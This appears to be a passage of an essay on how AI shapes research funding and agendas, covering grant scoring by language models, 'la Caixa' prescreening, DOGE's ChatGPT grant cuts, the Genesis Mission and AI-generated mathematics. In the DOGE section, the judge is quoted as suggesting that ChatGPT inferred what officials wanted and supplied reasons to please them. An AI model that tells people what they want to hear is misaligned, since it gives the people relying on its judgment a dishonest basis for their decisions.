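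Reviewers disagreed about grant proposals long before chatbots existed. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues obtained 2,267 proposals to UKRI from 2023, along with their scores, for *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026). The correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal averaged only 0.24. An earlier study of 4,000 social science proposals found a correlation of 0.2. Members of the final selection panels agreed more, at 0.38, probably in part because they had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own.

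Averaging several reviewers helps, but less than one might hope. If two reviewers correlate at r, the average of k reviewers correlates with the average of another k at roughly

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If two reviewers' scores for the same proposals correlate at 0.24, the average scores from two separate panels of three reviewers would correlate at 0.72/1.48, or 0.49. A funder that sent the same proposals to three new reviewers would get a noticeably different ranking.

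Thelwall and colleagues then had six open language models score the proposals. They chose models that could run inside UKRI's secure system, because proposals are confidential. Each model scored a proposal up to ten times, with slightly reworded instructions, and the researchers averaged the results. The scores from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.19 with a single reviewer's scores, almost as high as the correlation between two reviewers. Its correlation with panel members' scores was lower, at 0.14.

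The models received only two sections of each proposal, and larger models might do better. Thelwall and colleagues think such scores are too weak to replace the panel but might help to find the poorest proposals or stand in for one reviewer. Maximising agreement with reviewers is also an odd goal, because if reviewers mark down highly novel proposals, a model that matched them perfectly would do the same.

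### The "la Caixa" Foundation's screening models

The "la Caixa" Foundation, one of southern Europe's largest charities, runs a yearly competition for health research in Spain and Portugal. It receives 500 to 700 proposals and funds around one in twenty. Its reviewers complained that many were not ready for review. In *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the AI prescreening system that the foundation introduced in response, which several of them helped to build.

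The foundation uses three language models that are much smaller than ChatGPT and resemble the BERT model that Hao and colleagues used to recognise AI papers. Its technical partner trained them on the full text of earlier proposals, without applicants' personal details, and on reviewers' scores, which range from 1 to 8. For the 2023 competition, the developers put past proposals scoring below 5.54 in a bottom class, those from 5.54 to 6.19 in a middle class and the rest in a top class. The models flag a new proposal only if all three independently place it in the bottom class.

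Two experts who have served on the foundation's selection committees then read each flagged proposal quickly. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to full peer review like any other. The foundation ran the system in secret alongside its normal process in 2022 and began using it in actual selection decisions in 2023. The figures for 2025 come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which summarizes a Nature news story.

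| Competition | Proposals | Flagged by the models | Rescued by the experts | Rejected before peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 (21%) | 30 | 86 (on paper only) |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 (20%) | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 (17%) | 46 | 76 |

All flagged proposals in the trial went through the usual process, so the trial shows how they fared with ordinary reviewers. None of the 30 rescued proposals reached the final interviews. Of the 86 that the system would have rejected, one won a grant. Rejecting 86 proposals at random would have excluded four or five winners, so the screening worked much better than chance. It would still have excluded roughly one in thirty of that year's winners.

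As a check, the experts had also received 13 proposals that the models hadn't flagged, and they would have rejected one that went on to win. The quick human reading therefore makes mistakes of its own. Both winners that the experts would have rejected looked unlike the projects that usually succeed in the competition.

Requiring all three models to agree is a weaker safeguard than requiring three independent judgments to agree. In the trial, the models flagged about 30% of proposals on average. If they had judged independently, all three would have flagged about 15 of the same proposals (0.3³ × 546), but they agreed on 116. Some of this overlap occurred because some proposals really were weak. But the models learned from the same scores, and two are versions of the same underlying model, so they probably share mistakes as well.

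With three reviewers per proposal, the 2025 rejections saved the foundation only about 228 full reviews, or 11% of the total, but required 244 quick readings. Many of the experts in the trial doubted the method was worth the trouble, and some suggested drawing lots among the proposals that pass the initial screening. The foundation replied that any reduction in the reviewers' workload helps, and that other funders could use the method on a larger scale.

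### An objective learned from past panels

Under "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025, reviewers give 30% of the weight to the project's quality, 20% to its methods and plan, 25% to its impact and 25% to the team. The models learn which features of a text went with low scores in the past instead of applying these criteria, and nobody, including the foundation, can say exactly what those features are. The developers tried to identify them by removing one section of a proposal at a time and recording how the prediction changed. In one example, the prediction improved when they removed the section on ethical and social issues.

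The foundation checked its past scores for bias, including by gender and geography, and found no systematic problem, but a check of this kind wouldn't reveal a preference for familiar topics. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that the models may flag good proposals for being too innovative, and rely on experts to rescue them. Yet the same competition invites "unconventional approaches to health problems". An applicant who takes the invitation seriously is more likely to be flagged, and then depends on a quick reading by two experts who know that the models rated the proposal poorly. The experts worried that this knowledge would influence them. The foundation responds that they should rescue a proposal whenever they are unsure, since sending a weak one to review does little harm.

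Nobody can tell how many good proposals the system has rejected since it went live, because rejected proposals never get a score. *Funding by Algorithm*, a 2025 handbook for research funders, counts each rejection as a "win" for the system because it needs no further human work. The foundation also retrains the models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect the discarded proposals to serve as examples of the bottom class, so the models would learn partly from their own earlier flags. The same loop could affect a citation judge, though here two experts have at least confirmed each rejection.

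Applicants at least know about the screening, because the rules describe it, and they can opt out, according to the handbook. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues thought that applicants must be able to contest a rejection, but the 2025 rules allow no appeal. The foundation doesn't allow appeals against its human reviewers either, but those reviewers read the whole proposal carefully, unlike the experts who check the flags.

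In 2025, scientists rejected at the screening stage could still apply again. "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) bars scientists who led a proposal rejected at this stage from leading one in the next competition. AI was still part of the screening for the 2026 competition, according to a listing by fundsforNGOs. The foundation has a fair reason to discourage weak applications, but a wrongly flagged scientist now loses a year as well as a proposal. In the Dutch study, much of the damage came from rejected applicants not applying again.

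### A question typed into ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. Grant applications normally go through panels of expert reviewers, agency staff and a council of private citizens before the agency's head decides. Heads have followed the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time, according to testimony in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a ruling by a federal judge in New York.

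In early April 2025 the agency cancelled more than 1,400 grants that had come through this process, worth over $100 million. The ruling found that officials of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up to cut spending, made the decisive choices. Their targets included projects connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI).

One of the officials, Justin Fox, testified that he took the short description of each grant from an agency spreadsheet and gave it to ChatGPT with a standard instruction, according to The Verge Today's *Doge chatgpt grants canceled*. The instruction began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* quotes the rest, which asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and followed by a brief explanation. An official testified that he had not defined DEI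 for ChatGPT and didn't know how it understood the term, according to the Miami Herald (2026). DOGE staff put the answers into a spreadsheet alongside the agency staff's own recommendations. They also searched for keywords, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), and CBS News reports that they admitted they had not examined the applications.

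Asking whether a project relates to diversity "at all" sets a very low bar, since almost any project about people has some connection to it. The projects marked for cancellation included work on Holocaust history, Indigenous history and women's history, according to the law firm LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*. The question also had nothing to do with the quality of the research.

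It is unclear how much the answers mattered. The Verge Today reports that DOGE eliminated 97% of the agency's grants. If that is right, few grants can have survived because of the yes-or-no answers, which mainly served to supply reasons for the cuts. The judge, Colleen McMahon, wrote that ChatGPT may have inferred what the officials wanted and produced reasons to satisfy them, according to the Authors Guild, one of the organisations that sued.

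In July 2025 McMahon temporarily blocked grant cancellations for the Authors Guild's side but refused the same relief to a group of scholarly associations, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Blocked From Canceling Grants at Humanities Endowment* (2025). In May 2026 she ruled for both, finding that the cancellations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The cancellations would have been just as unlawful if officials had sorted the grants by hand, so the ruling offers little guidance to a funder that has legal authority and wants to use a chatbot.

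The government had to withdraw its cancellation letters but didn't have to pay the money immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the plaintiffs, had won $60,000 to write a book about a 1962 temple theft. Her year of funding would have ended a week before the ruling.

### Who wrote the objective

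The "la Caixa" objective comes from the judgments of hundreds of reviewers over several years. No single person chose it or can easily change it, which protects applicants from sudden political shifts. It also means that past reviewers' preferences determine which new proposals get a full reading.

An official could write the DOGE objective in a minute, apply it to every grant at the agency and override years of panel decisions within days. Because the word DEI was undefined, part of the objective came from whatever ChatGPT had learned about the term, so OpenAI had some influence over the answers, though nobody had asked it to. But the objective was a sentence, and once the lawsuit revealed it, anyone could read it and see what was wrong with it. A scientist who suspects that the "la Caixa" models are biased against her topic has no such sentence to cite as evidence.

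A funder could get some of the benefits of both by writing down its criteria and testing the trained models against them. For example, it could send a random sample of flagged proposals through full review every year, which would also show how many good ones it was losing. The foundation fully reviewed all the flagged proposals in 2022, and doing the same for 20 of the 76 rejected in 2025 would have taken about 60 reviews.

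### What public funders allow

Large public funders have been more cautious about letting AI judge proposals. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reported in 2024 that the US National Institutes of Health and the Australian Research Council had banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write reviews, because they worried about errors, bias and leaks of confidential ideas. A group of UK funders took the same position on peer review. In December 2023, the US National Science Foundation told reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved. In surveys, including one by the European Research Council, researchers mostly wanted AI to have only a supporting role.

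The NIH has also tried to reduce the number of applications it receives. In a July 2025 notice, it limited each lead scientist to six applications a year and said it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's own ideas. A cap reduces reviewers' workload without ranking proposals, but it also restricts scientists who have many good ideas and write their own applications.

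Most of these rules concern individual reviewers who paste confidential proposals into public chatbots. They are less relevant to a funder that runs its own model on its own computers, as "la Caixa" does. UKRI has opened its proposal data to researchers to test whether generative AI could ease the burden of review, and the study by Thelwall and colleagues used such data. Some smaller funders have gone further. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test on more than 200 past applications, in which AI matched non-specialist reviewers at identifying the proposals that the organisation had funded. Matching past decisions is useful for saving time, but it can't identify good projects that the organisation wrongly turned down.

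Public funders already use AI widely to choose reviewers, a less visible job than sorting proposals. China's National Natural Science Foundation, which receives hundreds of thousands of applications a year, uses an automated system to find and assign reviewers, as do funders in Canada, Norway and Russia. Switzerland's national funder compared its system's top five suggestions with the reviewers that people had picked. With a simple text-matching method, the system scored 81% in the life sciences and 85% in mathematics, natural sciences and technology, but only 67% in the social sciences and humanities. Swiss staff check the suggestions before using them.

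The way an AI system assigns reviewers can change which proposals win. Reviewers tend to be harsher on proposals close to their own specialty, so a system that finds the closest specialist for every proposal may lower scores in crowded fields, while a proposal in a new field with no specialists gets a more lenient reviewer. The system could also send an Alzheimer's proposal about inflammation to three amyloid researchers because they have published the most on the disease. The applicant would see only the reviews and could not tell that an algorithm had chosen the reviewers.

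## The Genesis Mission: a government sets the questions

The "la Caixa" Foundation and the DOGE officials used AI to sort research that scientists had already proposed. A government can also step in earlier, by announcing which questions it wants answered and reserving money, computers and data for them. The United States is doing this with the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He assigned it to the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories and looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

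The department's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The White House has also spoken of doubling research output, which is a different target. If the government paid for twice as many equally good scientists, output would roughly double, but productivity (output per scientist or per dollar) would stay the same. Neither target settles whether a cheaper reactor counts for more than a better theory of dark matter, though the programme's list of challenges gives a better indication.

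### The platform, its partners and the money

The order directed the department to build an American Science and Security Platform. It is meant to combine the laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, AI models trained on scientific data, AI agents, government datasets and robotic laboratories.

Companies supply part of the Genesis Mission's resources. The Department of Energy (2025) announced the first of these partnerships in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. By July 2026 a consortium included all 17 laboratories, five nuclear weapons sites and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, which had together committed more than $800 million, according to the Department of Energy (2026). By November, industry's commitments had reached $2.5 billion, according to Wilkinson's article for the news site FedScoop, *1 year into Genesis Mission,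 Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026).

Much of this is computing time and access to the companies' AI models. These gifts are hard to value, since a company may count them at the price it charges customers. They also influence research more directly than cash does, because a scientist with free access to one company's model will probably use that model. If many laboratories use the same model, they become more like the simulated community whose teams all took advice from one source.

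The public money is also hard to add up. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers contributions from more than 15 federal agencies, including datasets and research facilities as well as grants, so the total probably overstates the new money for research. The grants are smaller. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025), the department announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, most of it for national laboratories. It then opened a $293 million competition.

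That competition drew more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026), which relies on a blog post by Nvidia, a partner in the programme. The department picked 278 winners in July. In October it added 12 larger awards totalling $159 million, about $13 million each, and counted 297 projects in the first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). So at most about 6% of proposals succeeded, close to the "la Caixa" Foundation's one in twenty.

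### From the president's priorities to a project

The order and the department's announcements show who makes each decision:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Priority areas | The president, whose order names six, including nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors |
| The list of challenges | The Energy Secretary drafts it, and the president's science adviser reviews and expands it with other agencies |
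| Yearly changes to the list | The Energy Secretary, after consulting the adviser and the agencies |
| Which projects win | The Department of Energy, after a merit review |
| Who may use the platform | The Department of Energy, which vets users |
| What a project does next | The project's scientists and, increasingly, their AI agents |

The order gives neither scientists outside government nor the public a formal role in choosing the challenges. Congress can intervene through the budget. The Energy Secretary revises the list each year and must consider scientific progress, new national needs and "my Administration's research and development priorities". The department published its first 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, less than twelve weeks after the order.

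Outside scientists have more influence at the next stage. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects chosen in July, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Although companies lead few projects, they make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. The department said it used a "rigorous merit review process" but did not name the reviewers. It also kept the right to drop a selected project "for any reason" before signing the award.

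Some challenges leave the winners more freedom than others. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* sets precise targets for nuclear energy: AI should at least double the speed of building reactors and cut their operating costs by more than half. The largest July award, $60 million over three years, goes to this kind of work. The fundamental physics challenge only requires AI that can combine results from hundreds of experiments, and a physicist could fit almost any question about matter into it.

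Winning a grant also brings access to tools. The department runs the American Science Cloud, which connects models, data and computers across its laboratories. As of September 2026, only approved teams from the first phase of the Genesis competition could use it, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. At the July demonstration, FedScoop reported, presenters said the platform levels the playing field for participating institutions. It may do so among the winners, but a scientist who narrowly lost will compete next time against rivals with better tools. This could produce a Matthew effect like the one in the Dutch grants. The department could reduce it by opening the platform to good proposals that it couldn't afford to fund.

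The order also directs agencies to align their AI research with the mission and avoid duplicating one another's work. Avoiding duplication makes sense for datasets, since agencies can share one cleaned copy. It is riskier when choosing projects, because unfashionable ideas depend on having several funders who judge them independently.

### What the AI agents decide

In its recent documents, the department calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, the administration's new name for it. The agents it describes mostly work toward goals that people have set. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, scientists chose which valuable metals to separate from waste, and a system searches for the best method by planning and running experiments, learning from the results and picking the next conditions to try. It has recovered magnesium from the salty water that oil and gas wells produce, and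 samarium from old magnets.

A planned system at Argonne National Laboratory will search for ways to run nuclear physics calculations on quantum computers. Its agents will compare candidates by accuracy, error and the computing resources they need. A scientist who disagrees with these criteria can at least see them, unlike an applicant to the "la Caixa" Foundation.

URSA, an agent system from Los Alamos National Laboratory, has more freedom. Given a broad scientific objective, it can read papers, propose and refine hypotheses, write code and run simulations. A broader objective leaves more of the research agenda to URSA. Scientists have used it to look for new materials and to design fuel capsules for fusion experiments, and the department has adapted it for the Genesis platform.

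The 26 challenges include plans that would give agents more control. One describes agents that would invent and test methods of purifying plutonium and "deliver only the best options to scientists for review". Scientists would be choosing from a shortlist, the problem DeBardeleben warned about with facility time. Another would have AI plan and schedule experiments at nuclear research facilities, although the department wants approval steps and logs that operators can check. Because these facilities have limited capacity, the schedule partly determines which questions get answered. The goal of a third is AI that spots anomalies in physics data and proposes new theories. Deciding which anomaly deserves attention would come close to setting the agenda for a field.

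So far, officials choose the challenges, scientists propose projects within them, and agents choose steps within the projects. Nothing in the department's account of the competition suggests that AI ranked the 5,000 proposals.

### Jeannot's argument and the missing climate challenge

Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, thinks this arrangement lets a few political and industrial actors take control of the scientific agenda. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) argues that science has benefited from thousands of researchers following their own curiosity, often on questions that no committee had endorsed, which is how penicillin and prions were discovered. A huge programme run by a few actors follows their interests instead and is limited by their blind spots.

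In his second step, Jeannot argues that research outside the programme later becomes slower, less visible and harder to fund, even though it isn't forbidden. Political priorities change with elections, but the computers and laboratories remain and limit what the next government can do. Companies gain when scientists prefer questions that suit heavy computing and lead to products. He stresses that none of this requires a conspiracy.

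His main example is climate science, which he says the programme deliberately leaves out. None of the 26 challenges on the official list is about climate change. Eight concern nuclear weapons or nuclear security, and others cover fusion, critical minerals, data centers and the electric grid. One aims to increase the recovery of oil, gas and geothermal energy.

The challenge closest to climate science is predicting water supplies for energy production. It would use E3SM, a computer model of the Earth that the department originally developed as a climate model. The forecasts would cover weeks to years, whereas questions about climate change usually span decades. Climate scientists could still win funding under this challenge for work on clouds or rainfall, so the field isn't completely shut out.

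Whether the omission was deliberate is harder to establish. The first list came from the Department of Energy alone and also left out most of medicine. In July the White House published a list of 18 challenges across agencies that added childhood cancer, veterans' health and transport. Climate was still missing, although NASA's challenge includes Earth science and the Interior Department's includes water. None of the descriptions mentions the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which does much of the government's climate research. The White House had also announced that it would "break up" a leading center for atmospheric research, according to the American Institute of Physics. Together, these facts make Jeannot's explanation more likely than an oversight.

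The July list also supports his broader point. One challenge is to find the root causes of chronic disease, a favorite theme of Health Secretary Robert Kennedy, who linked it in the announcement to his slogan about making America healthy again. The question is worthwhile, but it appears near the top partly because Kennedy was health secretary in 2026.

Jeannot's prediction that other questions will become harder to ask is less certain, because it depends on the programme's size. He describes an infrastructure costing tens of billions of dollars. Government and industry have so far committed less than $8 billion, even counting gifts in kind, and Congress has not passed the budget that officials wanted. If the programme stays small next to the rest of American research, climate scientists may hardly notice that they are outside it, unless its money comes out of their funding.

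### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

Almeida (2026), writing on the blog of a company that offers AI tools to grant applicants, says officials have already redirected money from nuclear physics to Genesis, which needed $320 million. By his account, nuclear physicists at national laboratories learned in March 2026 that their programme budgets for the year would fall by about a third. Congress had rejected a proposed 7% cut to the department's Office of Science and kept its funding fairly steady.

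Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, disputed reports of this kind in a November interview (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Neither side's account settles the matter, because Almeida's employer sells to worried applicants and Gil is defending his own programme.

The Office of Science spends a little over $8 billion a year, so $320 million is about 4% of its budget. If officials had spread the cost evenly, nobody would have lost close to a third of their funding. Cuts that deep would mean that a few programmes paid for most of it or that something else also reduced their budgets. Still, when the total budget stays roughly flat, a new programme takes money from other work unless it pays for things the office was already doing.

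That exception may explain part of the disagreement. The October awards include an MIT project on the theory of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, and a platform for running particle accelerators. Gil could reasonably say that the money still goes to physics, but a physicist who studies atomic nuclei with detectors and has no use for an AI agent would reasonably say that it no longer goes to her kind of physics. To settle this, the department could publish each programme's spending before and after Genesis, separating AI projects from the rest.

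Gil has asked Congress for new money instead. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, Wilkinson reports, while a Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. "We are limited by funding," Gil told her. A separate sum from Congress would ease the pressure on other programmes and require lawmakers to decide openly how much to spend on Genesis. As of late November they had not agreed on an amount.

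### Who ought to set the agenda

Jeannot's complaint assumes that scientists left to themselves would set a better agenda than officials do. The classic defense of that view is *The Republic of Science* (1962) by Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. He compares science to a group of people solving a giant jigsaw puzzle. They will finish fastest if they work in sight of one another, because each can see what becomes possible when someone else fits a piece. If a supervisor directed every move, the group could go no faster than the supervisor could think. He argues that scientists likewise read each other's results and choose the next problem that suits their skills, and that no central office knows enough to choose for all of them.

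Polanyi also thought that nobody could predict the uses of basic research. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what practical use the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded six months later. This complicates the comparison between Genesis and the Manhattan Project, because the government directed the building of the bomb, but the physics behind it came from scientists who had mostly been following their curiosity.

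The main weakness of Polanyi's republic is that scientists who watch each other's work can all end up pursuing the same line of research, as happened with Alzheimer's. He also judged research by its scientific merit, but taxpayers can't decide on merit alone whether to pay for a study of dark matter or a better drought forecast.

Elected governments have a good answer to that second problem. The public pays for the research and lives with the results, and it can vote out a government whose priorities it dislikes, which it can't do to a journal editor or to a company that picks problems for its own AI. Governments can also organise work too big for any laboratory, such as cleaning and linking decades of federal data, and they can correct scientists' habits. A White House report from July 2026, *Science: A New Golden Age*, argues that peer review tends to disadvantage bold ideas, according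 to AIP. The experiment in which reviewers marked down highly novel proposals gives that claim some support. The report recommends "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer rescue an unconventional proposal that a panel would reject.

But few people vote on the basis of research policy. Appointed officials make the detailed choices, and they may be gone long before a 20-year study has results. The president and Congress are both elected, and they can disagree. If the department did move money that Congress intended for nuclear physics, the president's appointees overrode elected lawmakers, and it's not obvious which of them spoke for the public.

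Research priorities set by politicians can still include the climate. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, also has an official list of missions, and two of the five are about climate: helping regions adapt to climate change, and making 100 cities climate-neutral by 2030. Politicians chose the broad areas, then boards of outside experts worked out the goals and met with citizens. Most of the programme's money goes elsewhere, including about a sixth of its total budget to the European Research Council, which lets scientists propose any topic. Because the list lasts for years, a new government in one country can't easily rewrite it, but the EU is also slower to adjust it to developments such as capable AI.

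Philip Kitcher, who also devised the model of chemists dividing their labour, proposed a third answer in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He calls science "well-ordered" if its agenda matches the one that people representing the range of views in society would choose in an ideal discussion, even if that discussion never takes place. The participants start with their own wishes, learn from scientists what each line of research might achieve, and learn from one another whose needs are most urgent. Then they try to agree on priorities, and vote if they can't. Kitcher rejects leaving the agenda to scientists' tastes, and he rejects simple majority voting because voters may not know what research could offer them.

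The water challenge shows how the three views differ. Polanyi would let hydrologists and climate scientists decide whether to use E3SM to forecast next season's rivers or rainfall in 2070. The present government has chosen forecasts of weeks to years because it is concerned with energy supply. Kitcher's group would include a power plant manager who needs the seasonal forecast and a farmer who wants to know whether her children can still farm the same land. After hearing both, the group might well fund both forecasts.

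This is the fairest of the three procedures and the hardest to carry out. Nobody can assemble the ideal group, so anyone can claim that it would have agreed with them. A real panel of citizens would rely on experts to tell it which lines of research exist and how promising they are, so the experts' shortlist could decide the outcome before the discussion began. If the department briefed a panel on water using only its current list, the forecast for 2070 would never come up.

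## Mathematics: AI companies choose the problems

The officials who run the Genesis Mission still need scientists to apply for grants and laboratories to test ideas, but an AI company working on mathematics needs neither. A strong model can write a proof, and the program Lean can check every step if someone has stated the theorem in Lean's formal language. The company can therefore choose a problem, pay for the attempt and confirm the answer by itself. In autumn 2026, companies did this with several problems that had been open for decades.

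### How OpenAI came to Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether a smooth flow can develop a point where its speed grows without limit. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI said it began the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). It tried several problems with a new model, whose training had started four days earlier. About 10,000 AI agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the result in 88 hours.

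The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had already spent about a year on related questions in their own time, using Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. By 22 August Lean had verified their first AI-generated proof, and they began turning the AI's difficult arguments into papers that people could read. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster later asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from his work, and that the company denied any link.

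OpenAI said in a statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It also said that the proofs differ significantly. Willison thinks the company heard of others' success and saw an opportunity to show what its latest model could do.

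Even if OpenAI's account is complete, a rumour was enough to direct 10,000 agents at a problem. This is herding, and it took days, whereas among drug companies in Alzheimer's research it took years. The dispute also shows that a scientist who develops an idea with a company's model has to trust that company with her plans.

### Where the other problems came from

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced more results over the next three months. Anthropic published its result on 2 December in a five-page paper signed by its model Claude, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Google DeepMind posted its result the same day, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

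| Result | Source of the question | What mathematicians and physicists did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus | A conjecture from 1991 | Outside experts organised groups to understand OpenAI's new results |
| OpenAI: quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined | Half of a Millennium problem | An outside committee checked what the proof establishes |
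| Anthropic: some linear operators on an infinite-dimensional space leave no smaller closed subspace in place | A decades-old question | Anthropic's own researchers confirmed the argument |
| Google DeepMind: one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, about the statistics of objects called class groups | Predictions from the 1980s | The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the AI agents |

Where the companies described the model behind a result, it was one they had not released. OpenAI used an internal model on Navier–Stokes, Anthropic used one on invariant subspaces, and Google DeepMind used an internal version of Gemini 4. Other mathematicians therefore could not have used the same models on these problems.

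Mathematicians had posed all of these questions long before. Paul Erdős likewise posed a problem about distances between points in 1946, and OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models disproved a conjecture on that problem in May 2026. The companies decided which of the old questions to attempt, and when.

### What OpenAI says, and what mathematicians asked of it

OpenAI announced on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it did not release the details until 6 October. For about two weeks, a doctoral student working on a well-known open problem could not find out whether the model had already solved it. Announcing results without releasing them can discourage work on any problem that might have been solved.

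The advisory group in that title is the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about forming a board for the company, and they set up an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), a member, stresses in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nobody pays them and that they signed nothing restricting their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality. The group has no power over any company's decisions.

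The group surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) gives advice on publishing AI results responsibly, but it first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Capucci (2026) summarised the advice approvingly and highlighted the argument that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models.

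OpenAI went ahead and published its 722 manuscripts a week later, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

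Сизов (2026) compares the release with the group's advice in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI published quickly and gave some information about how the model had worked, but it did so for only ten manuscripts, and it ignored the request to stop. OpenAI says in the release that it uses open research problems to evaluate its models.

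That explanation helps show its likely ranking objective. A good test problem is hard and precisely stated, and a computer can check its answer. Plenty of important mathematics fits this description, but inventing a useful definition or finding a clearer route through an old theory does not.

By late October the company had changed its procedure. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to study the new results and advise on how to release them. The shepherds recommended a different release plan for each of three results, so outsiders influenced the release. But OpenAI brought them in after the results existed, too late to influence the choice of problem.

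Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI hasn't explained its procedure, its training methods or its failure rate. He is right about the procedure, but the company's figures imply a failure rate of about 91%, since the model solved 372 of 4,000 problems. Publishing the other 3,600 or so, together with what the model tried, would help mathematicians choose what to work on. In the simulations of biomedical research, publishing failures made discovery faster for the same reason.

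### Credit and the Yang–Mills committee

For the Yang–Mills proof, OpenAI approached a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. The committee explains in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that it had neither expected nor asked for the claim. A computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, so the committee concentrated on whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. At first, the theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

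They also found that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". Mathematicians had made similar complaints before. Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that some accused the company of research misconduct in August, after it published ten results from a model called Astra.

Credit affects the research agenda because a mathematician whose work made a famous proof possible would normally gain money, students and a say in what the field does next. If the company's paper leaves her out, she may get none of these. The company doesn't need a professorship, so the credit matters less to it than to her.

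For several weeks, the committee, five people whom OpenAI had picked, also decided when everyone else could study the details of a major result. It held back OpenAI's material while it checked the proof and the attribution, and other researchers objected. On 25 November it released everything it still had, marked as unassessed. Its members still think a short, fixed delay is useful, but they argue that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies. They want the physics community to set it through a professional society.

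### The Leiden Declaration

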